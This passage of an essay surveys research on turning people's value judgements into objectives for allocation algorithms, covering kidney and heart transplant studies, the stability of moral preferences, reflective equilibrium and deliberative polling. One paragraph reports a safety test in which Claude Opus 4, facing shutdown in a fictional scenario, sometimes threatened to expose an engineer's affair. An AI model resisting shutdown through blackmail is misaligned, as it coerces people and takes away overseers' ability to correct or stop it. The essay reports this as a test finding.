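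The board also replaced the curves for distance, so the change was larger than the new weight suggests. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.5 points less than an equally ill patient 250 miles away. Under the new ones, the difference is about 9 points. The penalty for the extra 750 miles rose sixfold, although the weight rose only by half. Someone who compared only the published percentages with the participants' answers would miss most of this increase.

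### Kidneys: choosing between two patients

Few people can readily say how many times more important one attribute is than another. In an earlier study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) simply asked people to choose between two patients. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm finds the swaps that give the most patients a kidney. Often several sets of swaps would give equally many patients a kidney, and the researchers wanted to use people's values to break the tie.

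The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour of considering it and 10 against, though the researchers had used it as their example. The next most common attributes were aspects of health that people can control, such as drinking, followed by other aspects of health.

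Freedman and colleagues reduced each attribute to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 participants judged all the pairs. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94 per cent of its comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6 per cent.

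The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use, with scores defined so that participants choose patient $i$ over patient $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. The most popular patient scored 1, and the runner-up, who was young and a light drinker but had had cancer, scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that participants choose the more popular of these two $1/1.236 = 81$ per cent of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. A score four times as high doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important, because nearly everyone may agree about a small difference. They also refused to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because they had not asked participants whether two patients of one kind should outweigh three of another.

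In 20 simulations of five years each, breaking ties this way left the share of patients who got a kidney at about 62 per cent, but the most popular kind of patient received one nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change was among patients whose blood type, or whose donor's blood type, made a match difficult. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers that kept the order but ran in equal steps from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed.

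That is reassuring for a tie-breaker, which needs only a ranking, but an objective that trades one goal against another also needs the sizes of the weights. The study also shows how easily prejudice could enter the weights through participants' answers. Participants ranked heavy drinkers below patients who had had cancer, and the questions did not establish whether they were thinking about medical prospects or blame. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using its weights for real patients.

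### Hearts: choosing between two systems

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked respondents about the results of a whole allocation system and left the choice of patients to a computer. Each question compared two hypothetical systems on six outcomes. In one example from the interface, the first system gained 9.7 years of life per donated heart and the second 10.4. The second also had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could prefer either system or say the two were too close to call.

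The researchers assume that each person has a linear utility function. They rescale each outcome so that 0 is the worst value in its range and 1 is the best, multiply it by the person's weight for it and add up the results:

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They don't have the ambiguity of the lung exercise because every outcome has a stated range.

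Each answer rules out some weights. To see how, suppose there are only two outcomes, life years with weight $w$ and waiting-list survival with weight $1-w$. A respondent sees one system that is 0.10 better on life years and 0.15 worse on survival. If she prefers it, then

$$0.10w \ge 0.15(1-w),$$

so $w$ is at least 0.6. A program that chooses its questions adaptively next asks about the middle of what remains. At $w = 0.8$, a gain of 0.10 in life years exactly offsets a loss of 0.40 in survival, so it offers her that trade. Whatever she answers, half of the remaining range disappears. After five questions, including the one that established the 0.6, only a range of 0.025 is left.

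With six outcomes, the remaining possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. The program chooses questions that divide the region near its centre. After at most 30 questions, it can switch to a second procedure, which starts with a list of millions of candidate weightings. The respondent ranks a small sample, and the program deletes every candidate that, given her answers, is no better than the current favourite. This second procedure is mathematically guaranteed to finish, whereas the first alone can stall.

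Choosing each question in light of earlier answers greatly reduces the number needed. In the researchers' simulations, 250 random questions were not enough to determine the weights. But a careless answer can rule out the region that contains the respondent's true weights, so the program leaves a small margin for error. When the simulated answers contained mistakes, the combined method had 30 per cent less error than another method that needed about as few questions.

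The 26 people who finished the real survey each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The table gives the average of their weights, which is only one way to combine them, and the standard deviation, which shows how much individuals differed.

| Outcome | Range, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
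| One-year survival of listed patients without a transplant | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year of listing | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

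Take the same trade as before, a gain of 0.10 in life years against a loss of 0.15 in survival. In ordinary units this is 1.7 more years per heart against a survival rate 7.5 percentage points lower. The average weights give

$$0.37 \times 0.10 - 0.28 \times 0.15 = 0.037 - 0.042 = -0.005,$$

so a program using them would narrowly reject the trade. It would accept if the gain were 2 years. The verdict is fragile, because a survival weight of 0.24 would reverse it, and with 26 respondents the standard error of that weight is about 0.04.

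### How well the weights predicted new answers

Each respondent then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, that the program had not used. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers. Leaving out the 12 that were "too close to call" raises this to 80 per cent.

Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2 per cent agreement, but they counted any error of up to 0.1 in utility as agreement. That allowance is generous, because the policy they later designed scored only 0.133 higher than current practice. The stricter figure is well above chance, but the weights still failed on about one new question in four. No respondent was asked the same question twice, so we can't tell how many failures came from inconsistent answers and how many from the assumption of linearity.

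Linear utility is a strong assumption. It implies that a drop in survival from 95 to 90 per cent is exactly as bad as a drop from 55 to 50, and that no outcome has a minimum level that people insist on. Zilberstein and colleagues defend it partly with a theorem showing that the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes if utilities can take any form in which more of a good outcome is never worse. But the theorem only describes how the number of questions grows, and does not show that a somewhat richer model of six outcomes would be impractical.

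The other defence is a test with language models. Half of the respondents, 13 people, had explained at least one choice in writing. Three language models predicted each person's ten new answers from their earlier choices and explanations. The linear weights were right 82.3 per cent of the time for this group. The language models were right between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent of the time on their own, and at most 79.2 per cent when the prompt also contained the linear prediction.

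The study doesn't isolate why the written reasons didn't help, but its design suggests some possible causes. Someone who writes "fairness matters to me" names an outcome she cares about, but not how many points of survival she would give up for it. Her choices already contain that information, and the program had picked its questions to extract it. The 13 people may also have been unusually consistent, as Zilberstein and colleagues suggest. The linear weights predicted their choices better than the whole group's, which left less for an explanation to add.

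One variant of the test kept the linear prediction when it was clear-cut and used a language model only for close calls. It did worse than the linear weights alone, because the language models replaced more correct predictions with wrong ones than the reverse. However, the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is only four questions out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. The result is decent evidence that linear weights are hard to beat with this information, but it does little to show that people's values are linear.

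### A policy trained on the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues next trained a policy to maximise the average utility function. They took the hearts and patients recorded from January to March 2019 and computed the allocation that would have scored highest with full knowledge of the future. They then used imitation learning to train a neural network to reproduce those choices using only what was known at the time. Because the network learned from these computed allocations instead of the hospitals' actual ones, the old priorities could not enter through its examples.

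The researchers tested the policy in a simulation of April to December 2019. They compared it with the current rules, which sort patients into 68 tiers; a "greedy" rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years; and the best allocation in hindsight.

| Result | Current rules | Greedy rule | Trained policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
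| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

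The trained policy improved five outcomes and worsened one: hearts travelled a fifth farther. This reduced utility only slightly because respondents gave distance a weight of 0.04.

The shares in the last row depend on where each scale starts. Waiting-list survival is about 87 per cent under every policy, and it adds about 0.21 to every score because its scale starts at 50 per cent. Subtracting 0.21 from every score would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but the current rules would then reach 0.38 of the best score and the trained policy 0.90. The proportion of the gap in score between current practice and the best allocation that a policy closes does not depend on where the scales start. The trained policy closes 84 per cent of this gap and the greedy rule 77 per cent.

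### Does this align the policy with human values?

Zilberstein and colleagues describe their policy as significantly better aligned with human values. Their evidence is partly circular, because they measured the improvement with the same utility function they trained the policy to maximise. A high score shows that the training worked, but not that people approve of the result. The study did not test for approval, for example by showing patients and doctors the simulated outcomes of the old and new policies and asking which they preferred.

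Even so, its main comparison holds without the survey, because the new policy scores higher than the current rules under nearly any plausible weights. To prefer the current rules on these figures, someone would have to weight distance at least 2.7 times as heavily as life years, whereas the average respondent weighted it about a ninth as heavily. About nine-tenths of the new policy's gain in utility comes from life years.

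The elicited weights matter more in the choice between the trained policy and the greedy rule. The greedy rule gains slightly more life years, and the trained policy gives more transplants to both disadvantaged groups. Their scores differ by only 0.011, so it matters whose answers produced the weights, and the lung exercise had already shown how much priorities can vary between groups. The sample was poor for this purpose. The invitation went to members of academic communities, and 14 of the 26 respondents had a doctorate. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded their answers. If some quit because they found the trades offensive or confusing, the remaining answers make people look more comfortable with trade-offs than they are.

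The survey also fixed the list of outcomes in advance, with advice from clinical experts. The list did not include access for children, which came first among the lung participants, and the simulation covered only adults.

The life years are predictions from a statistical model, which estimates how long each patient would live with and without a given heart. If the same estimates are used both to choose the patients and to score the outcome, a policy can score higher by picking patients whose benefit the model overestimates. Part of the increase from 4.5 to 10.1 years would then come from the model's errors and might not appear in a trial on real patients.

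Distance may also matter more than its weight suggests. A donated heart stays usable for less than four hours outside the body, and the simulation assumes that hospitals follow the policy's ranking. Participants who were asked about lungs also ranked distance last, and within three years of the new lung score's launch, the network was raising the weight on distance because too many lungs were going to patients out of list order.

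## Moving from first answers to considered ones by reflection

Zilberstein and colleagues' weights failed to predict some people's answers, and some of those people might have answered differently on another day. A designer who asks each person only once can't tell whether an answer reflects a settled view or a passing one.

### The same question on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least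 300 questions.

Some of the repeated questions were easy. In one, 99 per cent of answers favoured a patient who would gain 20 years and had two elderly dependants over a patient who would gain five years and had none. Others were hard, and the answers to one split 53 to 47. In that question, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but was obese and had waited only three years.

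Boerstler and colleagues asked people some questions repeatedly and measured how often each person departed from their own more common answer. This happened at most 1 per cent of the time on the easy questions, and on average 10 to 14 per cent of the time on each of the four questions that divided participants most (the paper's abstract says 10 to 18). In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated question at least once.

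These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they are. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict herself on about 24 per cent of pairs of occasions, if her answers vary independently. Someone who tossed a coin for 20 answers would score only about 41 per cent, because the measure counts departures from whichever answer came up more often. A program that always predicted the first person's usual answer would still be right only 86 per cent of the time. Some of the errors in the heart survey were therefore probably unavoidable, although not all of its questions were this hard.

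### Noise, indecision or a change of mind

Carelessness explains little of the instability. Careless answers should be quick, but on the hard question above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. In the larger study, participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

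Close calls explain more of the instability in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, which gave every patient a score reflecting that person's preferences. On the hard questions, answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.54). Under that model, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 picks the higher-scoring one 86 per cent of the time, so her answers can vary while her values stay the same. She may also be indifferent between the patients, in which case a designer shouldn't treat her answer as a preference. The patients still care a great deal who gets the kidney, so a program would then need some other fair way to choose, such as a lottery.

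Changed values are harder to detect. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions matched about 80 per cent of the time between models of the same person from different sessions, and 73 per cent of the time between models of different people. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of the same person were trained on one session each, whereas the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, and a model with less data makes more errors.

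The researchers also created an artificial respondent that always followed fixed rules, and its models agreed 89 per cent of the time. Real people were clearly less consistent, but either a change of mind or random wavering around fixed values could produce that drop.

The group's later work has somewhat better evidence of real change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and average instability on the repeated questions ranged from 6 to 20 per cent. Models trained on different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas purely random wavering would not grow with time. However, the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12), and the sessions spanned two weeks at most.

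Nearly half of the participants gave fairly steady answers to the repeated questions, and over the sessions they relied more and more on the few details that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, either of which would produce the same recorded choices. The participants may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better evidence. Or they may have tired of weighing eight details about each patient, which would favour their earlier answers.

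Another 153 participants gave unsteady answers and kept changing how much weight they put on each detail. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher when predicting their answers than when predicting those of the steadiest group. Technical remedies exist, but the right one depends on why the answers change. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if people are learning, while treating odd answers as random errors makes sense if they are tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to know people's reasons, because it is rarely possible to tell from choices alone why someone changed.

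A designer can therefore ask the important questions on at least two different days and ask for an explanation when the answers differ. This is expensive, and many people drop out. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part, but only 132 of those who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Stable answers also aren't enough, because a loan officer who distrusts career breaks might refuse the same applicant ten times in a row.

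### Reflective equilibrium

A considered value has to survive examination as well as repetition. The best-known philosophical account of how to examine one's values is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In 1979, Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version, in which a person's principles fit her judgements about cases, from a wide version, in which both also fit her other well-supported beliefs. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, sets out the wide version, which amounts to the following steps:

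1. Filter the starting judgements. Set aside any that came from haste, pressure, self-interest or ignorance of the facts.
2. Propose principles that would account for the judgements that remain.
3. Look for cases where a principle and a judgement conflict.
4. Revise either side. A firm judgement can overturn a principle, and a well-supported principle can overturn a judgement.
5. Bring in background theories, such as findings from medicine or psychology and ideas about fair procedures. Their support should come mostly from somewhere other than the judgements they are testing.

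A change at any step can create a new conflict, so the person repeats the steps until no conflicts remain. New evidence can later restart the process.

Suppose a hospital asks Nadia, a member of the public, how it should allocate kidneys. She says need alone should count, so a kidney should go to whoever would die soonest without it. The hospital then describes a 70-year-old who would live one more year without a transplant and a 30-year-old who would live two. The transplant would add 8 years to the older patient's life and 30 to the younger one's. Nadia chooses the 30-year-old.

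She first checks whether this judgement should count. She discards her answer to another question because she gave it while running for a train, and another because the patient reminded her of her brother. But when she considers the 30-year-old again a week later, with plenty of time, she makes the same choice. The judgement therefore counts, and it conflicts with her principle.

Before revising anything, she needs to know why she favours the younger patient. The hospital asks her to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who are equally ill and would each gain ten years. She has no preference, though she would still choose the 30-year-old if she thought older people had already had their share of life. Then she considers two equally ill 50-year-olds, one of whom would gain 5 years and the other 15, and she picks the one who would gain 15. She seems to care about the years gained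 and to use age only as a rough sign of them.

Nadia amends her principle, though she could have kept it and given the kidney to the 70-year-old. Need still comes first, but a large difference in years gained can now outweigh a small difference in need. She tests this on two patients, one who will die within a week without a transplant and one who can safely wait five years but would gain many more years from it. The difference in need is enormous, so the amended principle favours the dying patient, and she agrees.

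Then a doctor tells her that predictions of years gained are little better than guesses beyond ten years. (This claim is invented for the example.) Nadia revises her principle to count gains only up to ten years. The 30-year-old's advantage shrinks from 22 years to 2, which no longer seems enough to outweigh the 70-year-old's greater need, so she also reverses her original judgement.

A program that learned its reward function from Nadia's first answer might have put a weight on youth. Given two equally ill patients, it could choose a younger one who would gain six years over an older one who would gain nine, but Nadia's considered principle favours the older one. Freedman and colleagues' participants also strongly favoured 30-year-olds over 70-year-olds, and their answers do not show whether their reason was youth itself or the years a patient would gain.

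### What people do when they see a conflict

Nadia is unusually patient. Real people might ignore such a conflict, or drop their principle as soon as it became inconvenient. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this using gambles with prizes of up to $30. They offered participants simple rules, for example that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Participants who accepted a rule let it determine a choice for them, which could affect how much money they received. Around 85 per cent accepted.

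Participants then chose between gambles selected because they often lead people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed participants where their choices conflicted with the rules they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do some of each, or leave the conflict alone.

In 47 per cent of these conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and in just over a third they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices people changed as mistakes by those people's own standards. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, a 2023 study of gambles with unknown odds, also found evidence that people regarded some of their choices as mistakes after the researchers prompted them to think.

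These results support giving people a chance to revise their answers before a designer uses them. A record of choices alone would have misrepresented what many participants wanted. The results also show that pointing out a conflict often fails to produce an equilibrium. The rules in the experiment are close to logic, and breaking them hurts nobody. A moral principle such as "need alone should count" is much more debatable, so people may give up moral principles more readily than they gave up these rules.

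### A program that asks for reasons

Few designers can sit down with every user as the hospital did with Nadia. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system in which one language model leads the conversation and another then uses the transcript as a reward function. They tested it in a simple simulated world, a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards. Each orchard belongs to a computer-controlled character that can pick apples or collect rubbish. Participants had to teach the system what it means for one of these characters to behave respectfully.

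The system groups a large collection of recorded episodes by similar behaviour and shows the user a typical episode from each group. The user says in a few sentences whether the character behaved respectfully and why. The system then uses a language model to guess which features the user is relying on and to suggest others. For example, if the user seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard, the system might prompt them to consider whether picking up rubbish or stealing apples should matter too.

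The user replies to the guess and the suggestions. If their idea of respect has changed, they can explain the original episodes again. Once they are satisfied, the system applies what it has learned to a new set of episodes. For each one, a language model estimates the probabilities of the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.52 and 0.48, the prediction is very uncertain, so the system asks the user about that episode and adds the explanation to the transcript. There is little reason to ask if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

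To judge a new episode, the language model reads the whole transcript and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. It can take a sequence of actions into account, such as whether the character collected rubbish before picking apples. A simple reward for each separate action would not capture this.

Twenty-one people used the system for the orchard task, and nine used a version with dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Blair and colleagues compared the system with a similar one that had no reflective dialogue.

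| Task | Participants | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect in the orchards | 21 | 59% | 68% |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 9 | 53% | 65% |

The percentages are each system's accuracy in predicting participants' judgements of 20 further cases, where guessing would score about 50. Reflection improved accuracy by 9 and 12 percentage points, though the confidence interval for the car dilemmas was wide, from 4 to 27 points. The orchard conversations took 16 minutes on average. Participants defined respect in very different ways, and only one pair relied on the same set of features.

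Reflection may not explain all of the full system's advantage over the comparison system. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies, reports that the comparison system received only the explanations people gave before the reflective step. The full system also received explanations of later examples, so it had more to learn from. The 2025 paper, however, implies that both systems used the same number of examples.

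Another problem is that participants judged the 20 cases after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed someone's mind, her earlier explanations would predict her new judgements less well. The result shows that the transcript helped to predict what people thought after talking to the system, but not that their new views were more considered than their old ones. Asking them again a few weeks later would have been a useful check.

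The studies also did little to test revision. Blair and colleagues allowed one round of it, which 7 of the 21 people in the orchard study and 1 of the 9 in the car study used. According to the 2025 paper, the system ran on GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old, while the earlier account names the newer GPT-4 Turbo for the reflective step. A current model might ask better questions and make better predictions.

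For the car dilemmas, more examples helped more than reflection did. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79 per cent accuracy, while the dialogue reached 65 per cent with six labels. In the orchards, a similar network reached only 59 per cent with 30 labels. The dialogue was more useful when people had little time and disagreed about what a word meant.

### Prejudice in the starting judgements

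According to Brophy, several philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, object that a method beginning with people's judgements may simply organise their prejudices. Defenders reply that filtering removes unreliable judgements and that independent evidence can overturn even strong ones.

This reply only partly works for the loan officers. An officer who thinks that people with career breaks usually default would have to reconsider when he learned that 90 out of 100 would have repaid. But if he holds his distrust calmly and gains nothing from it, filtering will not remove it. He could also adopt a new principle that repayment figures cannot refute, such as that steady work deserves a reward. His views would then be fully coherent, but he would still reject the same people.

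Reflection is more likely to correct prejudice based on a factual mistake than plain dislike. A designer can make reflection more demanding by showing the person facts and cases they would not have looked for, or by having them hear from job applicants with career breaks in a group deliberation.

### More than one equilibrium

If Nadia had preferred the 30-year-old even when both patients would gain ten years, she could instead have adopted the principle that everyone deserves a chance to live to a reasonable age, which would also have fitted her judgements. Two careful people can therefore reach different equilibria, and perhaps one person can too, depending on which cases she considers first.

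Brophy reports the reply that people can compare equilibria much as scientists compare theories, by asking which covers more cases, fits the evidence better or is simpler. Defenders also argue that some disagreement between reasonable people is healthy. The comparison with science helps when one position depends on bad evidence. It helps less in deciding whether years gained or years already lived should count, because a simpler principle isn't necessarily fairer.

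A designer can at least test how much the order of cases affects the principles people reach. The hospital could take two similar groups through the same cases in different orders. If both groups end up with similar principles, the order probably matters little. If they don't, the hospital should treat the result as a range of defensible objectives rather than a single answer.

### When the questions steer the answers

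The person or program that leads the reflection chooses which conflicts to point out and which alternatives to suggest. In interviews after the orchard study, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. They may have gained the insight the designers hoped for, or they may have adopted a feature because a confident-sounding program mentioned it. The study had no group that received different suggestions, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

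The same worry applies to experiments on choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both of the main approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck anticipated part of this objection by also offering participants the reverse of each rule, such as the rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Participants accepted these reversed rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not agreeing with every rule they were offered.

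That is good evidence against blind agreement, but the reversed rules were absurd by design, so it doesn't show that people would resist a plausible rule that suited the questioner. In a shorter online version, people who scored lower on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit a rule. They may have had more mistakes to correct, or they may have been easier to persuade. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive.

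Language models make the problem harder to spot because they write fluently. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, thinks they could help people compare principles, find counterexamples and notice inconsistent judgements. He also warns that they may produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains. For instance, if Nadia said she cared about need and years gained, a model might offer her "a balanced approach to both" and leave out the cases where she has to choose between them.

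Designers can test whether suggestions steer people by randomly assigning different ones and comparing the results. If participants end up caring about whichever issue was suggested to them, such as rubbish or noise, the system is supplying many of the values it is meant to discover. The reflective step should also let people reject every suggestion, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants leave a conflict unresolved.

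### Language-model training as reflective equilibrium

Brophy argues that companies that train language models already follow something like wide reflective equilibrium. In his comparison, the text a model first learns from resembles a person's unfiltered judgements, and human rankings of the model's answers resemble considered judgements. Written principles, such as the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to guide training, help organise the considered judgements, while laws and scientific knowledge serve as background theories. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour look for conflicts.

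One of Brophy's examples comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of its model Claude Opus 4. In a fictional scenario, an engineer was about to shut the model down, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Brophy sees this as a conflict between the model's principles and its behaviour under pressure. He thinks the developers should resolve it by revising the training.

The comparison with reflective equilibrium is useful mainly because it shows what constitutional training lacks. In reflective equilibrium, a judgement about a case can overturn a principle, whereas Brophy says that companies using constitutional training tend to hold the principles fixed and adjust the model to fit them. He recommends letting evidence from particular cases change the principles too, and involving more kinds of people in writing them. He also suggests having several models argue from different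 moral theories, but only as a preliminary idea, which he doesn't test.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Brophy treats the constitution as both a set of moral principles and a background theory, but background theories are supposed to provide independent support. Human rankings also fall short of considered judgements if raters work quickly and see each pair once, since people reconsidered a noticeable share of their hard choices about kidney allocation within two weeks.

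Brophy stresses that a language model has no moral commitments to bring into balance, so its designers must do the reflecting. His proposal is best read as advice to them. They would collect judgements under good conditions, record which principle each one supports, and revise a principle when a well-examined judgement contradicts it.

### Extrapolated volition

All of these methods require people to do the thinking. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI could instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would then act on the wishes that humanity turned out to share.

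The idea is hard to dispute in a simple case. If someone asks for box A because she wants the diamond she believes is inside, but the diamond is in box B, she would presumably want box B. This corrects only her factual mistake. Predicting what a wiser version of her would want requires much more, because the designers must decide which changes to a person count as improvements, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that her behaviour cannot settle that question. A small error in the starting assumptions could also lead to a very different prediction after many steps of imagined reflection.

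Yudkowsky recognised that such predictions could be uncertain or contradictory, and he distinguished wishes that people would accept after a short explanation from wishes that they could not currently understand. This distinction is useful for more modest systems. The lender could predict that a borrower will prefer the two-year plan once she has seen the total interest, then test the prediction by showing her the figures and asking her a week later. It could not test a prediction of what she would want after a thousand years of thought.

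## Settling disagreement through deliberation and aggregation

Nadia decided to count the years a kidney would add, up to ten. Someone else could work through the same cases just as carefully and conclude that younger people deserve priority because they have lived less. The hospital needs one rule for deciding who gets its one kidney. It can help the two of them find out whether they really disagree, but it must then combine the answers they still hold.

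*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes two schools of thought on settling disagreement. Deliberative theory relies on discussion, in which people weigh each other's arguments. Social choice theory studies rules for combining preferences, such as voting. Designers usually need both, because discussion rarely ends in unanimity, and a vote without discussion counts opinions that people might have dropped after talking them through.

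### How a deliberative poll works

The best-studied form of organised discussion is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, often over a weekend. Participants read briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question a panel of experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the original survey again, in private. Nobody asks them to reach agreement. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinions would have changed without the meeting.

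Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on a poll of this kind with a control group. More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many policies that had sharply divided them, and they came to dislike each other less.

Such changes could come from group pressure, since people may follow a confident speaker or drift towards the majority. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) showed how this can happen by holding separate discussions among liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal, the conservatives more conservative, and the members of each group more alike in their views.

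Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the same effects in 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. If pressure were driving the changes, opinions within a group should converge, move further in the direction the group already leaned, or shift towards the views of its richer and better-educated members. None of this happened strongly or regularly. The mixed groups and balanced papers of a deliberative poll seem to prevent what happened in Colorado.

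In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that deliberation brought people's preferences closer to a common structure. It did not generally make them agree more about the answer, which conformity would have done. Suppose the options are to give a patient's youth no weight, some weight or a lot of weight. If everyone sees these as points on one line and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, their preferences are "single-peaked". The shift towards single-peaked preferences was greater on unfamiliar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, which fits learning better than pressure to conform.

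Single-peaked preferences also prevent cycles in majority voting. A cycle occurs when, for example, one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every policy loses to another by majority vote.

This evidence doesn't prove that good reasons caused the changes. Every group in a poll reads the same briefing papers, so a slanted paper could move them all in the same direction, and comparing the groups would not reveal the slant. An organiser could test for this by giving randomly chosen groups papers by different authors. The people who accept an invitation may also be unusually open to persuasion.

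### Public votes on a chatbot's rules

AI companies have borrowed parts of this procedure. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment in which 1,002 American adults helped write a "constitution", the principles that guide a chatbot's training. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never come across generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

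Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They did this individually, so they deliberated much less than participants in Fishkin's weekends. Moderators kept 275 of the 1,127 statements participants submitted, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not meet, such as keeping up with current events.

The team did not simply select the most popular statements. A program sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, and each statement $s$ received a score for "group-aware consensus":

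$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This multiplies the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.54. If 86 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.74. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so it would have excluded the first of these statements and kept the second. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the number of participants.)

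About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

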